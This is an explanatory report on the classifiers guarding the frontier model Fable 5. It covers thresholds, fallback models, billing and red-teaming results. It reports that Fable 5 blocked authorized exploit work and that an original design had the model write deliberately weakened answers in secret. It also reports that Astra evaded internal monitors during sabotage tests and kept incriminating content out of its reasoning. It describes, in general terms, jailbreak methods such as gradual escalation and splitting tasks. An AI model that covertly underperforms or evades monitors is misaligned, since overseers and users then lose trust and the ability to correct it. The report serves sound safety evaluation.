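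Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations, which probes read, than its final output. In Google's test, however, the preferred probe missed about twice as many newly written jailbreaks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The companies tested different probes in different domains, so Google's result does not refute Anthropic's claim, but it shows that reading activations does not by itself make a classifier hard to fool.

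Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends those in between to a language model. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every high-scoring exchange for a second check. Google's combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large.

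In this overall error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 10 times as much as a missed attack. The team chose this weighting because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never disturb ordinary users. A company more worried about a single missed attack could choose different weights and prefer a different classifier.

### Long agentic sessions

An AI agent can work for hours, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. The published tests provide limited evidence about such sessions. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens in their analysis of probes. Google's prompts were much longer but did not include an agent's actions.

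More steps give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless steps and the mistakes are independent. A 200-step session would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 2,000-step session about 63%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as security research. A developer could require stronger evidence before stopping a long session, but would then miss more harmful actions.

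Checking every step also takes more computing power. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, and acknowledged that this requires significant computing power. The monitoring checks whether the model is acting against its instructions, rather than whether a user is asking for something harmful. Even so, it suggests that developers can monitor agents' work broadly if they are willing to devote enough computing power to it.

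Reading the model's private reasoning could give a monitor more information about a long task. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. A monitor for long sessions therefore also has to examine the model's actions.

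### Harmful work split into harmless parts

An exchange classifier can connect parts of a harmful task in the same conversation, but its input doesn't include the user's other conversations. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would therefore miss an attack assembled from permitted steps in separate conversations.

Gradual escalation is difficult to detect even within one conversation. Google's preferred probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became malicious over several turns. It also wrongly flagged 11% of a set of harmless security discussions that resembled these attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20%.

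Splitting a task also makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine the answers. In the 2025 red-teaming, many of the more successful participants reworded harmful questions as innocent ones. Sharma and colleagues believed that many of the resulting answers were scored as more useful than they were. This difficulty probably hinders novices more than it hinders the expert teams that concern Anthropic most in biology.

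Developers can also combine evidence from many conversations. When an account accumulates enough flags, OpenAI analyzes it further with automated tools and, in some cases, human reviewers. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can give OpenAI an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. These measures work less well if an attacker spreads the work over several accounts or companies, or if individual requests never trigger a flag.

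### Content read from files

Much of the text an agent reads does not come from the user. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a large project that includes old exploit code for testing the project's defenses. A classifier that reacts to the most suspicious passage could flag this harmless request, but one that ignores file contents could miss a harmful request hidden in a file.

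Kramár and colleagues at Google partly tested this problem with long prompts. They placed harmful requests before, after or between collections of code, and compared them with ordinary programming requests accompanied by similar code. Their preferred probe did well on both sets. But they supplied all the files in one prompt, whereas an agent finds files as it works and may act on one before it opens the next.

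A file can also contain instructions from a third party who wants to take control of the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The user may then be the victim, so suspending their account would punish the wrong person. Developers rely mostly on training the main model to ignore such instructions. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If an attack succeeds, a classifier can still stop a harmful action, but it cannot always determine whether the user or the file's author wanted that action.

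## Setting the threshold and handling flagged requests

A classifier's score estimates how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. The developer has to decide what score triggers a block and what the user gets instead of the blocked answer. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably harmless, but reduced the burden on users by sending most of these requests to a less capable model.

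### How a score becomes a decision

Under the simplest rule, the system blocks every request that scores above a chosen threshold. The table shows which of four requests to Fable 5 the system would block at each of three thresholds, using scores invented for illustration.

| Request | Score | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine several exploits into one attack | 0.97 | Block | Block | Block |
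| Run a penetration test | 0.70 | Allow | Block | Block |
| List a company's public web services | 0.30 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Install a security patch | 0.02 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Fable 5's rules forbid the first two requests, and Anthropic would prefer to allow the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore classifies all four correctly, while 0.9 misses the penetration test (a false negative) and 0.2 flags the web services request (a false positive).

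Real scores overlap more than this. An attacker might disguise a request for an exploit so well that it scores 0.1, while a student's question about the history of malware scores 0.6. No threshold can block the first and allow the second. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer has to improve the scores, for example by retraining the classifier.

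The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm of answering a harmful request, and B the harm of blocking a harmless one. Blocking causes less expected harm than answering if

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block every request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Most blocked requests could then be harmless even if the classifier estimated every probability perfectly. The ratio between the two harms also differs between domains and models, which is a reason to use different thresholds. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and each type of risk, according to its developer guide *Refusals and fallback*.

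The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Classifier training data usually has a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, so the scores can be too high for ordinary users. A developer therefore has to test a threshold on real traffic before relying on it.

### Why rare harm makes strictness expensive

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The table compares two invented settings of a classifier.

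| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of benign requests blocked | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Benign requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
| Share of blocks that stop a harmful request | 0.19% | 0.05% |

The looser setting blocks about 526 benign requests for each harmful one it stops. The stricter setting stops 0.4 more harmful requests and blocks about 15,000 more benign ones, or 37,500 for each additional harmful request. By the rule above, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is at least 37,500 times as bad as blocking a benign one. That might be true of a request that could contribute to a pandemic, but it is unlikely to be true of one that could help someone deface a website.

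Counting requests one at a time understates the value of the stricter setting, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding, compared with about 69 at 1%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and may find a wording that works every time. Still, extra attempts take time and leave more flags on the account, which give the developer a better chance of noticing the attacker.

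### Fable 5's larger safety margin

Anthropic uses the safety margin to catch harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It says a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The margin also limits the damage if someone gets slightly past the classifier, because requests near the boundary are probably benign anyway.

Anthropic enlarged the margin for Fable 5 so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. On launch day, its engineers Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that they had tuned the safeguards first for robustness, and that this let Anthropic release the model faster for work outside biology and cybersecurity.

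Even people who welcomed the model noticed how strict its safeguards were. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, as calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, though this was a journalist's impression rather than a measurement.

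Anthropic says the size of the margin is adjustable. Its posts illustrate the margin with diagrams but give no threshold values, so outsiders can't tell how much of a change in blocking comes from moving the boundary and how much from more accurate classifier scores. Anthropic says that in the August biology update it moved the boundary to allow more benign requests and made the classifier better at telling them from dual-use ones.

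A wide margin helps most against harmful requests that score just below the normal threshold. It does little against requests disguised so well that they score like ordinary programming, because catching them would mean blocking ordinary programming too. A wider margin therefore can't replace a classifier that detects disguised requests.

### Four ways to respond to a flag

After a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it, send it to another model, pause the conversation or act against the account.

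| Response | What the user gets | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | An attacker gets no help from any of the developer's models | Someone with a harmless request gets nothing either |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | Harmless work can continue | The weaker model may still help an attacker |
| Pause | A choice between editing the request and sending it to a weaker model | The user decides which model answers | A long task stops until the user returns |
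| Account action | Tighter limits or a ban | It can stop someone who keeps trying | A mistake affects all of the user's work |

Anthropic prefers fallback for most flags on Fable 5, arguing that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. Fallback lowers B, the harm of a mistaken block in the threshold formula, so it can justify a wider safety margin. If the weaker model gives harmless users 90% of what they wanted, B falls to a tenth of its value, and the stricter setting in the earlier example becomes worthwhile at a harm ratio of 3,750 instead of 37,500.

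It also changes H, because an attacker gets the weaker model's answer too. H should then include only the harm Fable 5 could do beyond what Opus would do.

Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically after a flag by default, but users can turn this off in the settings, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a less capable model. Pausing suits someone who would rather reword a question than accept a weaker answer. It is less suitable for an agent working overnight, which would make no progress until morning.

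Action against an account, such as Anthropic's bans for distillation, depends more on a pattern of behavior than on one request. Anthropic also says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is refining Opus 5's safeguards partly by considering signals of how far it can trust an account. This could spare established customers some mistaken blocks, though a new customer making the same harmless request might not benefit.

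OpenAI has also used fallback for cybersecurity. When its monitors detected high-risk cyber activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, it routed the traffic to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cyber skills. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted to keep helping people whose work looked suspicious while withholding the strongest model. OpenAI combines such measures with more account-level control, such as Astra's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts, whereas Anthropic's published fallback rules for Fable depend mostly on the content of the conversation.

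### Why cybersecurity and biology have different fallback models

A fallback model has to be clearly weaker than the main model in the domain the classifier guards, but it can be strong in everything else. The best choice is therefore the most capable model that doesn't provide dangerous help in that domain. The best fallback can differ between domains, because a new model may improve more in one than in another.

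At launch, Fable 5 sent flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes as close to Fable 5's general intelligence at half the price. By August, Anthropic had made Opus 5 the fallback for biology but kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

In biology, Anthropic says Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to new and dangerous discoveries. It therefore gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's, which don't cause a fallback. A biologist whose question Fable 5 blocks can get a better answer from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8. The weak point, as described earlier, is that the two models score about equally on some biology tests.

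Opus 5 remains behind Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but Anthropic considers it capable enough to need its own blocks. Opus 5's classifiers flag requests for exploit generation, penetration testing and vulnerability searches in compiled programs, and pass them to Opus 4.8. Sending a flagged exploit request from Fable directly to Opus 4.8 avoids a second check by Opus 5's classifiers, which would probably flag it again.

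The table shows where Anthropic sends flagged requests from three of its models.

| Type of request | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback; Opus 5 usually answers |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback; Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract reasoning | Differs between apps and API | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

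Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 and better at biology, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable's. This also makes it unsuitable as Fable's fallback for biology. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the only models developers may use as fallbacks for Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reported in November that Fable 5.2 kept the same two fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology.

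Anthropic's pages treat distillation inconsistently. According to the Fable help page, requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, or even the summary of it, fall back to Opus. The developer guide recommends no fallback for attempts to extract reasoning and tells developers to change the prompt.

In an early outside test, fallback worked as described. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age, in *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, that Fable 5 handed every turn of real, authorized exploitation work to Opus 4.8. The test also shows that fallback can hinder defenders, because Fable 5 handled O'Reilly's authorized work as it would an attack.

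### What developers receive through the API

Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on for each request. They can let Anthropic choose the model or list up to three permitted models for the API to try in order.

If a developer hasn't set up a fallback, a blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A second field can name the category, such as cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction. Software that checks only for error codes will miss the refusal. An agent could then treat an empty reply as a finished step and continue without the result it needed.

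Fallback can also fail if Opus is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit. The API then returns the original refusal, which may include a suggested model to try later. When an agent starts other agents, each one needs its own fallback setting. Bricken and colleagues note that when one agent in a group triggers a classifier, only that agent moves to Opus, while the others stay on Fable. One project can therefore contain work by two models of different ability.

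If the classifier stops Fable partway through an answer and the program displays text as it arrives, Opus continues from what Fable has already written. The user keeps that text, so the classifier has to act before the answer becomes dangerous. If the program waits for the complete answer, the API drops Fable's partial text and Opus answers from the beginning.

### Who pays for a blocked request

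At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before Fable 5 produced any output. By September 2026, it had begun charging for these requests in three categories: biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract reasoning. It still did not charge for them in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in those three categories.

Suppose a researcher sends Fable 5.1 a biology question with 100,000 tokens of attached papers. If the classifier blocks the request before any output, the researcher still pays $1 for the input, at $10 per million tokens. If Opus then answers, the researcher pays for that answer too. There would be no charge for the blocked request if it were about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price of $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, so the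 blocked biology request would cost 80 cents on that model.

The charge does little to deter attackers who send short prompts. Ten thousand blocked attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200 on Fable 5.1, which a criminal group or a state could easily afford. Attackers who include long documents or conversations, or who run large distillation campaigns, would pay much more.

Honest users can also pay for blocked requests that Anthropic doesn't count as mistakes, such as when a virologist developing a vaccine asks a question that the biology rules forbid to the public. The number of false positives can be low partly because few people work in a field, so a low number doesn't show how much the charges cost legitimate scientists.

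If a classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the input and for the output already sent, whatever the category. It does credit users for one cost of switching models. To save computing, the API can store a processed copy of the earlier conversation, called a cache, but each model needs its own. Under the launch rules, writing a new cache cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading an existing one cost a tenth of it. For 100,000 tokens on Opus 4.8, then priced at $5 per million, that is about 63 cents to write and 5 cents to read. With the credit, the user pays the read price, as if the whole conversation had taken place on Opus.

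### When earlier text causes another flag

A suspicious file can trigger a classifier more than once. Suppose the classifier flags a programmer's request for Fable to explain an old exploit in a project. If the programmer then asks for help with a spelling mistake, the classifier may flag that too, because the exploit is still in the conversation.

Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memories, search results, files and content from connected services, so a user may not know what caused a block. Sending the same message again usually fails, and in biology each failed attempt can lead to another charge.

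Users can edit the message that caused the flag. Anthropic's guide to refusals during streaming tells developers to remove or change the refused turn, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Starting a new conversation without the suspicious material also stops the refusals, but the model loses useful context.

Anthropic usually handles this by staying on the fallback model. In its apps, Opus remains selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. On the API, later requests in the conversation that allow fallback go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids repeated blocks and their charges. But one mistaken flag can keep the user off Fable for many harmless questions, so the number of classifier blocks understates how often people receive the weaker model.

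### The hidden limits on frontier model development

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, users saw a notice if a cybersecurity or biology request went to Opus. According to Goldman, the original system card stated that Fable would still answer requests for help developing frontier language models, but with measures "to limit Claude's effectiveness" that users could not see. A researcher could therefore ask for help building a system to train large models and receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

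Some press reports didn't clearly distinguish weakening answers from rerouting requests. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Fable 5 would reroute users' questions to an older model, sometimes invisibly. In the original design, Fable itself wrote the weakened answers. The launch-day developer guide is consistent with that design, because it lists cybersecurity, biology and reasoning extraction as the categories of blocked request and doesn't mention frontier model development.

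Anthropic disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Most users would never have encountered them, but the affected requests would have come largely from people who study or build AI models, who were also the most likely to care about the limits.

Critics objected to the limits and to the secrecy around them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling that Anthropic would secretly reduce his access to the model. Understanding AI reported that others worried the limits would interfere with benchmarks and public-interest research. A benchmark score is hard to interpret if the limits may have weakened some of the model's answers and the tester can't tell which.

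Hidden limits also make the classifier's mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its safeguards, but someone who receives a weakened answer instead of a notice may conclude that the model is bad at the task and not report it. A hidden false positive also does more harm than a visible one, because the user may act on the poor answer instead of looking for help elsewhere.

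Hiding blocks can improve security, because a rule-breaker who sees that a prompt failed can more easily find one that works. This applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic notified users. More secrecy would be hard to justify for frontier model development, especially since Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe that risk was.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier AI research while limiting others, which would increase its advantage. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who need to develop AI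 methods for diseases such as cancer.

Anthropic says the classifier is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The company justifies it mainly on safety grounds, but its developer guide describes the category as help with developing competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. As with distillation, the commercial rule is broader than safety requires.

Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within about a day. Late on June 10, it announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. On June 11, it replaced the description in the system card and noted the change in the card's revision list. By October, its help page listed frontier model development alongside cybersecurity and biology as a reason for a visible fallback, and the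 API had a category for frontier model development.

The change addressed the objection to hidden weakening but kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Interconnects credited the company with quickly addressing a key concern but said the correction didn't fully restore trust. Anthropic later added a similar classifier to Opus 5.5, so it evidently still considers the restriction useful.

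Whether users learn of the switch also depends on where they use the model. Anthropic's own apps always show a notice. On the API, the response identifies which model produced it, but the company that built the product decides whether to show this to its users. Someone using Fable through another company's research tool could therefore receive an answer from Opus without knowing it.

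## Testing whether harmful requests get through

How strict a classifier needs to be depends partly on how many harmful requests get past it. Developers cannot count these reliably in live traffic, because a request the classifier misses usually looks like ordinary work in the logs too. They therefore attack their own safeguards before release and ask outsiders to do the same. The table shows the main types of test.

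| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests with the classifiers on and off | How dangerous the unguarded model is, and whether the classifiers stop people who ask openly | Whether they stop people who disguise their requests |
| Fixed sets of harmful requests | Whether the classifiers recognize known examples, and whether an update has made them worse | How they handle attacks that are not in the set |
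| Red-teaming by people or programs that adapt | Roughly how much effort it takes to get past the classifiers | That no other attacker could do it with less effort |

Nearly all the published evidence on Fable concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 and 5.1 have no comparable section on attacks against the biology classifiers. However, the researchers who developed the classifier method had red-teamed earlier versions with narrower weapons rules.

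### Capability tests with the classifiers on and off

The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes it. The model has to build an exploit and can earn up to 16 points for steps ranging from triggering a crash to running code of its choice. Anthropic found that, with all safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

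Anthropic reports a similar result for a wider group of cyber tests in its launch post. It set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress on any task. The company concluded that Fable 5 gives users no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

However, nobody in these tests tried to evade the safeguards. The prompts openly asked for exploits, so a filter that blocked every prompt containing the word "exploit" might have done nearly as well. The conclusion holds for attackers who ask openly but may not extend to those who disguise their requests.

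On the Firefox exploit test described earlier, run without classifiers, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would therefore have a model about ten times as likely to succeed at this task as the fallback model.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra under ordinary and vetted access, described earlier, similarly shows that the safeguards block most harmful requests made openly, but it doesn't measure how well they would resist a determined attacker.

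### Fixed sets of harmful requests

Developers can rerun the same list of harmful requests each time they change a classifier. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used examples from its prohibited and high-risk dual-use categories, and the classifiers got the maximum score. Such lists can also reveal gaps, as when Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs.

A perfect score is limited evidence that a classifier works well, because the developer chooses the examples and may have trained the classifier on similar ones. Once a classifier reaches the maximum, the test also can't show whether a later version is better.

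One of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5 with harmful requests, both alone and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The requests concerned planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defenses, and each test consisted of one message and one answer. Fable 5 complied with none of them. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it tested.

But the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The partner's result shows that Fable 5 resisted techniques that were already public, which probably stops many casual attackers, but not that it could resist a new technique from an expert.

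A fixed set of requests also has to match the domains the classifiers cover. On Anthropic's general set of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, Fable 5 gave harmless responses 96.94% of the time and the unguarded Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The set includes subjects the classifiers were never meant to cover, such as illegal drugs and self-harm, so the similar scores don't show that the classifiers are ineffective.

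### Task-specific and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by breadth. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one cyber task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Suppose an attack has ten blocked steps and each jailbreak takes five days to develop. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step would spend 50 days developing them. A universal jailbreak would take five days, and the attacker could then reuse it for other attacks or sell it.

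A jailbreak can also fall between these extremes. The institute's first jailbreak worked on individual questions in several areas of cybersecurity but did not make Fable 5 carry out long tasks. A few answers might be enough for an expert, but a novice would probably need the model to do the whole job.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity considers a jailbreak's breadth, how much it adds to what public tools offer, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak may add very little if weaker models can do the same work, as Anthropic found when it reviewed a later report with Amazon.

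### People who adapt their attacks

For most of the red-teaming of Fable 5, Anthropic created realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed, it was probably because its safeguards had worked rather than because the task was too hard. This choice also means that a successful jailbreak on one of these tasks does not prove that an attacker gained anything beyond what older models offered.

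The table summarizes the results that Anthropic published at launch.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step malicious work |
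| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, and about five more on another technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |

The figure of 1,000 hours comes from the public bug bounty, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 ran with the same classifier and a similar probe trained for it. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but it was short and Anthropic required participants to verify their identities, which limited the number of attempts.

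Participants in both bounties also had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker with an API account could do both.

Trajectory Labs also worked mainly with Opus 4.8 and very similar safeguards. It used a single strategy to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, a type of task that Opus 4.8 rarely completed even without safeguards. The team had developed the strategy against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. This matches Anthropic's expectation that its classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but can still fail.

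The institute's results are the most worrying because it tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards and was still making progress. After about two more days, its jailbreaks sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task from start to finish. Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute was still testing it.

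The institute's times of a few hours and two days show that experts could make substantial progress in much less than 1,000 hours. But the institute warned that these were interim results and that it had needed time to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the times don't show whether Fable 5 is easier or harder to jailbreak than other models.

Several hackers found jailbreaks for particular tasks or questions, but none found a universal jailbreak. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* overstated this result, reporting that none of the hackers who tried to bypass the safeguards succeeded. Quartz (2026) reported it more accurately and added that the US government, the UK institute and other organizations had spent thousands of hours in total on red-teaming.

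### What 1,000 hours without a discovery can show

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three helps to interpret a test in which nothing happened. Suppose that testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability that they find none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

To find the 95% upper bound on the rate, set this probability to 5%:

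e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3 / T

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the upper bound on the discovery rate is about one every 333 hours. At any higher rate, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A bound of one discovery per 333 hours is a fairly weak guarantee, because ten people with 40-hour weeks would work that many hours in less than a week. If the testers had spent 3,000 hours on the same system without a discovery, the bound would fall to one per 1,000 hours. Lowering it to one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a discovery.

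The public can also spend far more time on a model than testers do. Suppose 5,000 people each try to jailbreak it for two hours after release. Even if the true rate were one discovery per 10,000 hours, about a thirtieth of the bound, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would succeed.

A bug bounty also fits the calculation's assumptions poorly, because participants differ greatly in skill. If 990 of the 1,000 hours came from people who could never find a universal jailbreak, and 10 came from experts who find one every 20 hours on average, the test would still find nothing 61% of the time (e^(−0.5)). That result would look reassuring even though an expert could expect to succeed in less than a week.

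Attackers learn as they work, so a person's later hours can be more productive than their first. One person may succeed near the end of 100 hours, even if a thousand people who spend one hour each all give up before they understand the system. Attempts in the public bounty averaged about 36 seconds, if Anthropic's estimate of the hours is right. Many participants may also have tried the same well-known techniques, in which case later attempts added little information.

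Bounty participants also have different incentives from real attackers. A participant may stop when the reward no longer seems worth the effort. Anthropic continued its private bounty as hourly paid work, partly because it worried that such a difficult task would not keep people engaged. A criminal group that expects to make millions from an attack could persist much longer, and would have no reason to report what it found.

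Some differences make real attacks harder. Anthropic can ban an attacker's account, but it lets authorized testers keep trying. Bounty participants were also told exactly what to attempt and whether they had succeeded. The true rate for real attackers could be lower than the rate for testers, but 1,000 uneventful hours of testing cannot show by how much.

The rule is more useful for comparing claims than for estimating the risk of an attack. Under it, for example, the private bounty's 2,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.15% per submission. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 similar submissions would expect about 15 successes.

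### Automated attackers

Programs can repeat the same attack on several models, which makes comparisons fairer. Anthropic built an automated red-teamer from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The red-teamer had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short offensive task. If the safeguards blocked the red-teamer, it could go back to an earlier point or start again.

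The attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its usual safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much harder to get past than the earlier models'. The 5% figure is less informative on its own because it depends on the attacker and the choice of tasks.

Anthropic says that most of these tasks are simple, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and that it has not seen successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Simple tasks may be easier to disguise because they resemble ordinary computer administration. A longer attack gives the classifiers more chances to recognize it. The 5% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

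The test could also overstate safety, because the attacker was a less capable model than its target and a stronger one might find better strategies. Developers have to keep improving the attacker, or the test will become easier to pass as models advance.

Researchers have also published attacks on models guarded by classifiers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

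### Tests of Fable 5.1 and 5.2

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from the automated test, added seven, and ran the attacker eight times against each model. The tasks included ransomware, data theft, self-replication and the exploitation of known flaws, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal. Anthropic also ran the revised test on Fable 5 and found the two versions about equally robust.

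Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 directly this time. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which ran the bug bounties with Anthropic, used its own automated attacker in 24 scenarios with known vulnerabilities. The attacker got the model to identify flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, which the rules allow, but not to produce a working exploit.

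Gray Swan's attacker also tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded with none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. By the rule of three, the success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as about 3%, assuming the attempts were independent.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from the model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic judged that one was permitted work to find and fix a flaw. In the other 10, the testers had split the task into requests that the rules allow.

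Six of those 10 sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical final steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 gave the testers little uplift. This is an expectation rather than a test result, and Anthropic could check it by giving the weaker model the same tasks with and without Fable 5.1's answers.

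In these four sessions, the classifiers made no mistake under their own rules, yet the testers ended up with an exploit. A developer that reports only jailbreaks, where its classifiers fail to enforce the rules, would miss this kind of harm.

Anthropic found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. Its example of that severity is a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers high uplift. This claim is weaker than saying that no universal jailbreak exists, because a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not be rated critical.

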